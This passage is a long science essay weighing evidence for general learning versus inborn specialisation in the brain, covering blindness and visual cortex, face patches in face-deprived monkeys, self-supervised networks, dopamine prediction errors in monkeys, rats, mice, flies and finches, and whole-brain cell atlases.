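Much of the cortex's usual layout survives blindness from birth. When people born blind explore faces or scenes by touch, activity rises in the same regions that respond most strongly to the sight of faces or places in sighted people. An area that normally responds to visual motion responds instead to moving sounds and touches. Even in people born without eyes, spontaneous activity in neighbouring visual areas rises and falls together in a pattern that matches the normal map of the visual field. One explanation is that each region handles a kind of task, such as judging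 shape or motion, whichever sense supplies the information. On this account, inborn connections help determine which region handles which task.

But the visual cortex of blind people also becomes active when they listen to sentences or do arithmetic. The activity is stronger for complicated grammar than for simple, and people with more of this activity do better on grammar tests. Grammar isn't a kind of shape or motion, so the explanation by task doesn't account for this activity. A rival hypothesis is that the cortex starts out "cognitively pluripotent", able to take on very different functions, and that a region's connections and experience determine which ones it acquires.

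If the rival hypothesis is right, people born blind should use their visual cortex for thinking more than people who lose their sight as adults, whose cortex has already specialised. This is true for spoken language and mathematics. But people who lose their sight later also come to use part of the fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain, for recognising voices.

### Reorganisation or abilities already present

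Tamar Makin and John Krakauer think that neuroscientists have misread most of this evidence. They count a cortical area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and affects behaviour by doing so. They argue that no known case meets all three requirements. They think that what looks like one area taking over another's job is usually the strengthening of something that was already there.

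David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. In a normal kitten, most of these cells already respond to both eyes to some degree, so the open eye's existing influence only had to grow. Textbooks often describe this misleadingly as the open eye taking over the closed eye's territory.

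Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to blindness. Visual cortex may receive weak signals from touch and hearing in everybody, and these signals may simply become stronger when vision is missing. Many of the effects seen in blind people are in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch in sighted people. There is some causal evidence that blind people rely on visual cortex. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because the pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did. Visual cortex might help with Braille, but it should hardly matter more than the touch area. The effects of repeated pulses also spread beyond the spot where they are applied.

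In reply, Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain activity that varies with the difficulty of a sum or the grammar of a sentence. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the visual cortex itself works out grammar. Xiao and colleagues also report that this tissue has unusually strong links with language and control networks in blind people, so activity that tracks grammar could come from those networks. To settle the matter, researchers would have to disrupt the visual cortex without affecting neighbouring regions and find that understanding suffered.

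The ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer, who take it seriously. The auditory cortex did receive a new input, though only through surgery, and it did develop an orientation map. But the ferrets' task was to detect a light, which doesn't require a map of angles. Telling wide stripes from narrow ones is more demanding, but it doesn't test the perception of angles either. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, detecting a signal, to an unfamiliar source. Sur's laboratory had suggested something similar, that the primary sensory areas all perform certain standard operations on whatever input reaches them.

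Jacob Cannell, who defends the idea that the brain is a universal learning machine, rejects evolved modularity in the cortex, the view that each cortical region relies on complex inborn circuitry for its own task. He calls the combined evidence against it decisive, citing the ferret experiments, blind people's use of visual cortex for echolocation, and devices that let blind people "see" through the tongue. The ferret experiments do make evolved modularity very hard to believe for the primary auditory cortex, because circuitry built only for sound would not produce cells tuned to the angle of an edge.

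Makin and Krakauer's explanation of the ferret results fits Cannell's view surprisingly well. If hearing and vision use the same operations on different inputs, that is roughly what a single cortical algorithm would look like. But the result is hard to extend to the rest of the cortex. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, whose structure is quite different from that of a primary sensory area, and they deny that the cortex is pluripotent at any age. Cosmides and Tooby are mostly concerned with mechanisms for tasks such as detecting cheats and choosing mates, on which a ferret's auditory cortex has little bearing. Calling the experiments decisive is therefore too strong, because Cannell needs much more than evidence that one general kind of sensory cortex can serve two senses.

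### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face perception is closer to the problems that evolutionary psychologists have in mind, since a social animal has to recognise its companions. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see any faces. The keepers wore welders' masks, played with the infants several times a day, and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved. The monkeys lived behind a curtain in a room with other monkeys, which they could hear and smell but not see.

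The researchers then scanned these monkeys and four normally reared ones while they looked at pictures. Each normally reared monkey had several face patches in the usual places. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none that passed the statistical threshold. To check whether the weak responses were real, the researchers compared each monkey's pattern of face responses across sessions, leaving out the parts of the cortex that preferred objects. The average correlation was 0.72 in the normally reared monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones, so any face preference the deprived monkeys had did not stay in the same place.

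The rest of their visual cortex seemed healthy. They had patches for bodies and scenes in roughly the normal positions, and a normal map of the visual field. Their hand patches were, if anything, larger than usual, averaging 311 voxels against 202. Poor general health or a dull environment would be unlikely to remove the face patches and spare the others.

Arcaro and colleagues conclude that experience is necessary for a face patch to form or to survive, since an inborn patch might disappear from disuse. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, repeatedly scanned normally developing macaques between the ages of one month and two years. They found that a selective response to faces emerged during that time, which suggests that there is no patch at the start to lose. The scans could have missed earlier face selectivity, though. Arcaro and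 Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, note that other researchers have recorded individual face-selective neurons in macaques only five and a half weeks old.

The experiment would have had the same result if a genetic programme built face patches only after the animal had seen faces. The best reason to doubt this explanation is that similar patches form for things for which no genetic programme could have evolved. Arcaro and Livingstone describe young monkeys who learned to tell human symbols apart and developed patches for those symbols, in much the same position in each monkey. People who played a lot of Pokémon as children have brain regions that respond preferentially to Pokémon characters.

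If experience makes the patches, something else must explain why they form in the same places. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute this to the map of the visual field, which exists throughout the visual cortex of newborn monkeys. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces fall repeatedly on the part of the map for the centre of gaze, and face patches form there. Walls and landscapes fill the edges of vision, and scene patches form in the part of the map for the periphery. Cells for central vision also cover small areas, so they respond more to short, curved contours, while cells for the periphery respond more to long, straight ones. The central part of the map would therefore be somewhat better suited to faces than the periphery, even in an animal with no inborn idea of a face.

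Blind people who have never seen a face still have a region that responds when they touch one, which is hard to reconcile with this account. However, they have had experience of touching faces, while the monkeys probably had little chance to touch any face but their own because their keepers wore masks.

### What a newborn brings

Some researchers believe that babies are born with long-distance connections suited to particular categories, and that these connections determine which patch of cortex will later prefer faces. Kubota, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture*, tested this in 42 infants aged up to six months and 21 adults. Their scans traced bundles of nerve fibres by following the movement of water along them. On each infant's brain they marked where adults have regions for faces, bodies, words and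 places, and recorded where the fibres from each of these locations ended.

They then trained a computer program on the fibre patterns of all but one participant and used it to identify the remaining person's regions. It named the right category 83 per cent of the time and was about as accurate for newborns as for adults. The connections of a future face region are therefore distinctive before the baby has had much chance to learn about faces. The newborns were four weeks old on average, so they had some experience of seeing, but the large fibre bundles are present at birth.

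Another of their results weakens this evidence for inborn face and place networks. The program was right 97 per cent of the time when it named a region's tissue type, which is defined by how densely cells are packed in each layer. Regions for different categories had similar connections if they shared a tissue type. For example, one face region and one word region lie in the same type of tissue, and in each of them about 60 per cent of the fibres to early visual areas go to the part that handles the centre of gaze, compared with about 27 per cent for the place region.

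Babies aren't born ready to read, so the fibres of a future word region can't be there for reading. Kubota and colleagues conclude that tissue types and the map of the visual field are the inborn principles, and that these later lead a given spot to favour some categories over others. This agrees well with the explanation of the monkeys' patches. It also means that much useful structure is inborn, even if none of it is specific to faces.

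Brain responses in young babies are harder to interpret. In human infants between three and six months old, the regions that prefer faces in adults respond more to films of faces than to films of scenes. Arcaro and Livingstone are not convinced that this is a response to faces as such. Their infant macaques also responded more to faces than to scenes, but did not respond more to faces than to objects until later. The films also differ in how much movement they contain and where in the visual field it occurs. Even a response to faces as such could be learned, because a three-month-old has already seen a lot of faces.

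Newborns' preference for face-like patterns is better evidence of something inborn. Researchers often attribute it to the superior colliculus in the brainstem rather than the cortex. Mark Johnson and colleagues proposed that structures below the cortex guide a baby's first looks towards faces and that the cortex takes over later. In a 2018 letter, Livingstone supports that model but rejects the idea of an inborn face template, and points to simpler biases such as a difference in sensitivity between the upper and lower visual field.

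This still conflicts with the finding that monkeys raised by masked keepers did not prefer to look at faces when they finally saw some. Arcaro and colleagues took this to mean that the preference isn't innate. But newborns may instead have a weak bias towards faces that fades if they see none in the first weeks or months. This bias would only need to direct the baby's gaze towards faces, and the cortex could learn the rest from what the baby saw.

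### A general learning rule in artificial networks

None of these experiments isolates the learning rule, because every animal also has inborn wiring, a body and needs. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, used artificial networks to test what a general learning rule can produce by itself. They studied eight networks trained on a large collection of photographs by *self-supervised learning*, which means without labels for what each picture contains. The network learns to describe a picture in a way that changes little when someone crops it or alters other superficial features, and nothing in this training singles out faces or places.

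Janini and Cichy searched the final stage of each network for units that preferred faces or scenes, much as a researcher uses a localiser to find such regions in a volunteer's brain. About 3.6 per cent of the units preferred faces and 3.2 per cent preferred scenes, and they kept these preferences on two further sets of pictures. Some units in an untrained network with the same design seemed to have preferences at first, but these disappeared on the new pictures, so the training had produced the specialisation.

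The researchers then compared these units with the main face region and the main place region of 32 people, using 40 kinds of picture. The average correlation between networks and people was 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for places. Some of that agreement is trivial, because the researchers had picked the units for responding more strongly to faces or scenes. When they excluded the category each set of units was picked for, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83.

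The networks' responses matched people's in some peculiar details. Face units responded more to bubbles than to metal gratings, and more to round chairs than to angular ones. Place units did the reverse. Face units also responded more to animals than to objects, even when the pictures were too scrambled to recognise. They responded to the accidental "faces" that people notice in household objects. Place units responded more to an empty room than to the same walls and floor jumbled up.

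Other effects appeared in people but in only some of the networks:

| Response found in people | Networks that showed it (of 8) | Networks that showed the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Face region: the difference between faces and objects matters more than the size of the picture | 4 | 1 |
| Place region: the difference between scenes and objects matters more than the size of the picture | 2 | 5 |
| Place region: stronger response to empty rooms than to groups of furniture | 3 | 4 |
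| Face region: stronger response to cartoon faces than to objects | 1 | 4 |
| Face region: stronger response to eyes alone than to objects | 4 | 3 |

The remaining networks showed no clear difference. Some of these failures may come from the training pictures. Only about 0.2 per cent of the pictures showed an empty room, whereas babies spend much of their time looking at walls, doors and ceilings. The failures with eyes and cartoon faces are more interesting because eyes matter so much in social life. Training on a richer set of faces might correct them, or the brain might have an additional pressure to learn about faces. Janini and Cichy cite evidence on both sides. Networks that learn only to recognise faces are worse than general ones at predicting activity in face regions, but training on faces brings a network closer to people's judgements of which faces look alike.

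Janini and Cichy claim that general learning is sufficient to produce most of these responses. They don't claim that the brain must work this way, or that the face region has no special function once it exists. Comparisons between networks and monkeys also need care. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network on pictures from which they had removed every face. It still developed units that preferred faces, though less exclusively than usual, and it was not significantly worse at telling faces apart. The monkeys raised without faces, however, developed no reliable face patches. So networks can produce responses similar to the brain's without learning in quite the same way.

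Even so, it is now reasonable to believe that one general rule can produce several specialised regions if it starts with suitable wiring and receives suitably biased input. But Janini and Cichy's networks never received a reward, and no picture had a higher or lower value than any other.

The monkeys did have things they wanted. Those raised without seeing faces looked mostly at hands. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that animals look at what is important to them and that the cortex then specialises in what they look at. Their experiment doesn't show what made hands important. It could have been food, play, touch or just movement.

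## Recordings of dopamine and whether there is one teaching signal

To study how a brain learns that something is worth having, researchers need to record an animal's brain while it learns when to expect something it wants. From the mid-1980s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz made such recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons send fibres to the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas, where they release dopamine when they fire.

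### Juice, a light and a missing drop

When a monkey received an unexpected drop of fruit juice or morsel of apple, between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst. Their responses did not differ between juice and apple. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth caused no such burst.

In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due.

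Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this pattern to the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, which is the reward received plus the value of what comes next, minus the value expected beforehand. If the juice is worth 10 and the learner doesn't discount the future, the rule gives these results:

| Event | Reward | Value of what comes next | Value expected beforehand | Error | Dopamine neurons |
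|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Burst |
| Juice follows the light | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No change |
| No juice follows the light | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | Pause |

The light still causes an error after training because nothing warns the monkey that it is about to come on. The pause is the most striking of these responses because it occurs when nothing has happened outside the animal. It comes more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must store when the juice is due as well as that it is coming. To reproduce this, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain has a separate signal, with its own adjustable prediction, for each moment since the light. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do that.

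Later recordings made the match more exact. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response grows with the size of the error, and a delayed reward causes a pause when the reward was expected and a burst when it arrives. The match is worse for disappointments, because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, which leaves little room to signal how bad a disappointment is.

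A neuron could fire in proportion to an error without causing any learning. The evidence that dopamine does cause learning comes from an effect called *blocking*. Suppose a rat has learned that a light means food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Under the rule, this happens because the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error during blocking. They stimulated rats' dopamine neurons using optogenetics, a technique for switching genetically altered neurons on with light, and the rats then learned about the added cue. Other researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons, which had the same effects as a disappointment.

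More recently, Campbell and colleagues gave mice a learning task in which direct stimulation of dopamine fibres replaced the usual water reward. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that their findings support the standard account, which had drawn criticism for several years.

These experiments became the best evidence for a general value-learning procedure in the brain because the dopamine signal carries so little information about the kind of reward. A burst that is the same for apple and juice could also train an animal to value a companion or a place, and a single rule for learning every kind of value would need a signal like this. But the monkeys were working for food and drink, so the recordings did not test whether approval or fairness produces the same prediction errors.

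Schultz and colleagues also recognised that an animal learning only from an error broadcast as a single number can't tell which need or object caused the error. It might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suggested that other parts of the brain identify the reward, while dopamine provides the error signal for learning.

### Errors about things with no value

Animals also learn about things that don't matter to them at the time. A child may notice that a neighbour's footsteps follow the squeak of a gate, long before the neighbour starts bringing sweets. Once the sweets begin, the next squeak pleases the child, even though the child hasn't heard the gate since the footsteps became valuable. The temporal-difference rule can't explain this, because every reward and value was 0 while the child was learning that footsteps follow the squeak, so every error was 0 and the rule would have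 stored nothing.

Psychologists study this kind of learning with a procedure called *sensory preconditioning*. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues used it with 14 rats in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025). The rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no food. Then B came with a food pellet and D with nothing. When the rats later heard A and C again, normal rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C. They had never received food after A, so they must have put together "A leads to B" and "B leads to food".

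The researchers had given the rats a protein that glows more brightly in the presence of dopamine. They measured the glow through optical fibres in the nucleus accumbens, at the bottom of the striatum, and in the dorsomedial striatum, higher up. During the stage without food, all four sounds at first caused a peak of dopamine, which shrank as the sounds became familiar. The peaks shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C.

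Costa and colleagues reversed the order for five more rats to test whether the second sound in any pair is simply less interesting. The dopamine peaks for B and D returned immediately when these sounds came first. The researchers also swapped the partners for another six rats, so that D followed A and B followed C, to test whether rats learned only that some sound follows A. Dopamine rose again, though more slowly, over one to three seconds, so the rats had evidently learned which sound to expect.

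Once the experiment included food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward errors, although these were weaker in the dorsomedial striatum. One signal in one place seems able to reflect both kinds of surprise.

A defender of the older view could say that sounds always have some value to a rat, because a new sound might bring useful information or because the rat might suspect that any sound in a box where it has eaten could mean food. Costa and colleagues reply that rats don't learn to work for sounds used in this kind of training. They add that if A and C had been valuable in themselves, their dopamine peaks should have grown, as B's did when B began to predict food. A defender of the older view would therefore have to say that the sounds have a value that has no other effect.

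The last stage of the experiment fits their account less well. The normal rats treated A as more promising than C, but A caused no more dopamine release than C did. An earlier study had found a difference in the firing of dopamine neurons at this stage. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release does not always match the neurons' firing. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. They did find that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, removed the rats' preference for A and reduced the dopamine response to it.

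Not all recordings show prediction errors about neutral events. *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli* compared juice with pictures that brought no reward. Dopamine neurons did not pause when an expected picture failed to appear, and few responded differently to predicted and unpredicted pictures, although the whole group showed a small difference. So prediction errors about neutral events may depend on the species, the task or where dopamine is measured.

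If Costa and colleagues are right, dopamine supports a more general kind of learning than Schultz and colleagues proposed, because it can help an animal learn which events follow which, whether or not any of them are valuable. But the amount of dopamine can't indicate that the rat heard D when it should have heard B. Either another signal must carry the identity of the sound, or different dopamine fibres must carry different parts of the information.

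### Different mixtures in different regions

Even in the original experiments, between a fifth and nearly half of the dopamine neurons did not show the standard responses. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that researchers have since found dopamine neurons that differ in their active genes, targets and firing patterns, and many of these patterns look nothing like reward errors. The standard pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens.

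*Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) measured dopamine in four brain regions at once in each of seven thirsty mice. The mice learned that a tone meant water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld the water after the tone, or blew a strong puff of air at the mouse.

| Event | Dorsal striatum and nucleus accumbens | Prefrontal cortex and amygdala |
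|---|---|---|
| Unexpected water compared with expected water | Larger response to unexpected water | No significant difference |
| Expected water withheld | Dopamine falls | Dopamine rises |
| Air puff | Dopamine rises | Dopamine rises |

Bouchard and colleagues modelled the response in each region as a weighted sum of the reward error and the physical intensity of the event. Intensity had about the same weight everywhere, while the reward error had a larger weight in the striatum. Relative to the striatum, dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala therefore mainly reflected intensity. The division isn't complete, because a large drop of water caused more dopamine than a tiny one in all four regions. While nothing was happening, dopamine levels in the two striatal regions rose and fell together, as did those in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, but levels in the striatal pair were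 not linked to levels in the other pair.

The model assumes, for example, that a puff of air is a stronger physical event than a drop of water. Its two components also overlapped, because the puff was both the most intense event and the worst one. The regional difference remained when the researchers changed how the model treated the puffs, which is reassuring. However, a fibre records the average dopamine over hundreds of micrometres, so it can't show whether each neuron carries a mixture of signals or neighbouring neurons carry different ones.

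The response to the air puff is hard to explain under the standard account, which predicts that an unpleasant surprise lowers dopamine. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, had argued that punishment and attention-grabbing events have only limited effects on dopamine neurons when experimenters use proper controls. The response may still fit the standard account if it has an early part caused by the event's noise and touch, and a later part that depends on the event's value. Bouchard and colleagues found that the response to intensity came about 50 milliseconds before the response to value, so a strong puff could raise dopamine before the animal's brain had evaluated it.

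Other dopamine neurons do the reverse of what the rule requires. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes neurons in rats that fire more when an expected reward fails to appear and less when an unexpected one arrives. The increase accompanied the rats' switch to a new attempt. It might help a rat try again after a failure, when a pause in the ordinary dopamine neurons would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done.

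Dopamine is only one route by which information about a reward can travel through the brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, looked for this information across the whole mouse brain, and 12 laboratories recorded neural activity during the same task. A mouse saw a pattern on one side of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the middle. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one was followed by a burst of noise and a two-second wait. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas.

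The researchers could tell whether the mouse had been right from activity in nearly every region they analysed, using the fifth of a second after the outcome. Other information was much less widespread. About 0.5 per cent of neurons reflected which side the pattern appeared on, and about 4 per cent reflected the mouse's coming choice.

Mice lick when they get water, so this activity may reflect movement rather than a reward signal broadcast to the whole brain. In many regions, activity rose and fell about ten times a second after a reward, in time with the licking, but not after errors. Meshulam and colleagues think movement accounts for more of the activity than reward does. To separate the two, they suggest stimulating the dopamine system directly, so that there is nothing to lick, or comparing brain activity during the same licking movements when the mouse wants water and when it no longer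 does. Until someone does this, the map gives a reason to doubt that only a few "value areas" respond to outcomes, but it doesn't show that every region learns from reward.

### Rival accounts of dopamine

Some researchers think that the error account is wrong, or at best covers a small part of what dopamine does. One reason is a 2013 finding that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though such a reward should cause no error. To many researchers, this *ramp* looked more like value itself, or like motivation to keep going.

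Defenders of the error account reply that the error grows near the goal if the estimated value rises more and more steeply there. If the estimates go from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, for example, the steps between them grow from 1 to 2 to 4. This explanation works only if the curve comes from how the brain represents distance, because ordinary learning would otherwise remove the errors. Dudhabhate and Costa count ramps among the findings that a modest change to the model can explain.

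Coddington (2023) proposes a more radical change, in which dopamine sets the learning rate rather than signalling the error. On this account, dopamine also trains a *policy*, a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, without the brain first having to learn how much the situation is worth. Animals with different initial dopamine responses to reward differed in how their behaviour developed, but not in how a signal resembling the cue's value developed. Artificially changing dopamine by realistic amounts also had several effects that value learning doesn't predict.

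If this is right, the dopamine experiments are evidence about how animals learn what to do, but much weaker evidence about how they learn what is good. A child could then learn to show her drawings to a friend without storing any estimate of how valuable the friend's praise is.

Some evidence suggests that dopamine also helps build habits. Greenstreet and colleagues describe "action prediction errors", which compare what an animal does with what it usually does in that situation. Learning from these errors would strengthen a frequent action whether or not it was rewarded. Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding* reports that the dopamine neurons involved are of the type that dies in Parkinson's disease, which might explain why patients lose habitual movements such as walking while keeping more flexible ones. The researchers are still testing whether blocking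 the signal stops habits from forming. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) reports that striatal dopamine changes as mice pass from one brief movement to the next, even when they wander with no task or reward.

Two other proposals are that dopamine marks events that deserve attention, or that it helps an animal learn what causes what. Costa and colleagues point out that the attention account is hard to separate from their own, since an event deserves attention partly because nothing predicted it.

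These rival accounts involve errors, learning rates, habits, attention and causes, none of which is specific to food, mates or allies. Replacing the standard account with one of them would therefore do little to support an evolutionary psychologist's case for specialised mechanisms. That support would have to come from how the brain divides up the signal.

### One rule or several

The fruit fly has the best-mapped division of this kind. A fly learns which smells are good or bad in a structure called the mushroom body. About 2,000 neurons carry information about smells through it in parallel fibres, and *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning* identifies 15 compartments along these fibres. Each of the 20 types of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two compartments. Dopamine released in a compartment changes the connections between the smell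 neurons and that compartment's output neurons, so the same smell can acquire a different meaning in each compartment.

Reward and punishment activate different types of dopamine neuron in the fly, so its teaching signals are specialised by content. The wiring of these neurons is part of the fly's normal anatomy. An essay in Asterisk magazine cites this as support for Byrnes's view that the inborn parts of a brain send many different training signals to the parts that learn.

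A single type of dopamine neuron can have several roles. According to *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, flies need one type to learn from electric shock, high heat and bitter taste, and the same type lets hunger control whether a fly acts on its memory of sugar. The neurons that serve another compartment are involved in memories of courtship and of sugar, and also respond when an expected shock doesn't come. Neurons with so many uses are hard to match to a single problem that the fly's ancestors faced.

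Output neurons also send signals back to the dopamine neurons, so what the fly has learned in one compartment can influence the teaching signal in another. *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* links this wiring to the fly's ability to learn that a cue is bad because it comes with another cue that is already bad. Specialised channels can therefore take part in the same general process by which value spreads from one cue to another.

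The 20 channels would count as separate algorithms only if they used different procedures to change their connections. If one channel receives signals about sugar and another receives signals about shock, but both change their connections in the same way, they are running one algorithm in parallel on different inputs. If one channel learns faster than another, they are running the same algorithm with different settings.

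*Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules* found that the compartments have distinct rules for storing and revising memories of smells, even though they all receive the same information about the smell. The researchers could not say what causes the difference. It might be how each type of neuron releases dopamine, or which of four dopamine receptors a compartment relies on, and I would count either as a setting. It might also be the connections between compartments, which would be better evidence for different procedures. The fly is therefore the strongest case so far for several algorithms, but it isn't conclusive.

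For mammals, the parallel version seems more likely. Several groups have proposed that different dopamine neurons carry errors for separate values, such as one for food and one for water. That would solve Schultz and colleagues' problem of the thirsty animal that learns to approach food, and it would explain why dopamine neurons respond when a reward of one kind replaces an equally good reward of another. The neurons that fire for missing rewards could follow the same rule with the sign reversed. The rule would have to be extended further to cover the rats' errors about sounds, because the brain is then predicting an event rather than a value, but it still compares what happened with what it expected.

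Dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala fits the idea of one teaching signal least well. It rises for water, for missing water and for a blast of air, so it is a poor guide to what is good. It may be useful for directing attention. If so, the brain uses dopamine for two purposes, and the second is not a rival way of learning values.

Songbirds show that the same rule can apply even when the reward is unusual. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises alone thousands of times without food or praise. *Correctness is its own reward* points out that such a learner has to construct its own reward function by comparing what it hears itself sing with what it is trying to achieve.

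Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded dopamine neurons in finches that heard some of their own syllables distorted as they sang. Firing fell after a distorted syllable. It rose when a syllable that was often distorted came out clean, at the moment when the distortion would have occurred. In a further test, the researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so a clean version gives an error of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) reports that the neurons did respond more to the clean version of the syllable that was distorted more often. The birds were comparing each attempt with their own recent singing as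 well as with the song they were aiming for.

Those experiments used artificial mistakes, but dopamine also tracks how well young finches sing as they learn naturally. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) found that it rose with the birds' better attempts and fell with their worse ones. Dopamine also helps finches maintain songs they have already learned. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found a pulse of dopamine at the start of each song sequence. When they suppressed dopamine at those moments, the songs of adult birds slowly deteriorated.

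The finch's error signals resemble the monkey's, except that the reward is a good note instead of juice. A note's value is partly learned, because each bird copies its own tutor, and it also depends on company. The Asterisk essay describes error signals that are sharp when a male practises alone but suppressed when he sings to a female. A finch can learn what the song sounds like by hearing a tutor, but that can't by itself explain why matching the song should be rewarding. The essay attributes this to an instinct for copying older birds. Dopamine recordings can't test that explanation on their own, because they pick up the error only after another circuit has evaluated the note.

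## Cell atlases, stimulation and how much motivation is built in

To find out how much of the brain's circuitry for judging things good or bad is inborn, researchers have counted the cell types in each brain region. They have also switched particular cells on and off to see what an animal then wants.

### Sorting neurons by the genes they use

Almost every cell in an animal contains the same genes but uses only some of them. A gene in use produces RNA, so the RNA in a neuron shows which genes that neuron is using. To make a cell atlas, researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or cell nuclei and measure the RNA in each, which gives them one number per gene for every cell. A computer program groups cells with similar numbers, then keeps dividing the groups until the remaining differences are too small to matter. The final groups are called *clusters*, and each is a candidate cell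 type. Researchers lose track of where each cell was when they separate the tissue, so they also measure RNA in thin slices of intact brain and match the results to the clusters.

Two teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain in December 2023. For *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured RNA in 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. Their program kept dividing the nuclei into smaller groups as long as at least three genes clearly distinguished the groups. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neuronal. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem.

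Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, started with 7 million cells and kept the 4 million that passed their quality checks. They sorted these into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them made up of neurons, then grouped the clusters into subclasses and the subclasses into classes.

| Neurons | Classes | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
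| Cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas, excitatory | 4 | 38 | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby regions, inhibitory | 7 | 52 | 1,051 |
| Thalamus and habenula, excitatory | 2 | 10 | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 6 | 73 | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory, dopamine and serotonin | 6 | 84 | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 4 | 75 | 1,040 |

The last three rows hold about three-quarters of all the neuronal clusters, even though the cortex, together with the hippocampus and olfactory areas, is 4 to 15 times as large as any other major part of the brain. Few people had expected this distribution. Hongkui Zeng, a senior member of the second team, told The Scientist, in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*, that the researchers had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex.

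Some clusters appear in two rows of the table, because neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble some in the amygdala and the neighbouring pallidum. This is slightly awkward for Byrnes, who assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus to the steering subsystem, and so splits a continuous family of cells between the two.

### More copies or more types

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the first of the two atlas teams, later proposed an explanation based on Byrnes's division of the brain in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They suggest that regions that learn grow by adding more copies of the same few cell types, because a general learning algorithm needs more storage and very few special parts. They compare this with enlarging an artificial neural network without changing its design. This kind of growth would also help explain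 how the human lineage could double the size of its cortex, compared with the chimpanzee's, in only 6 million years.

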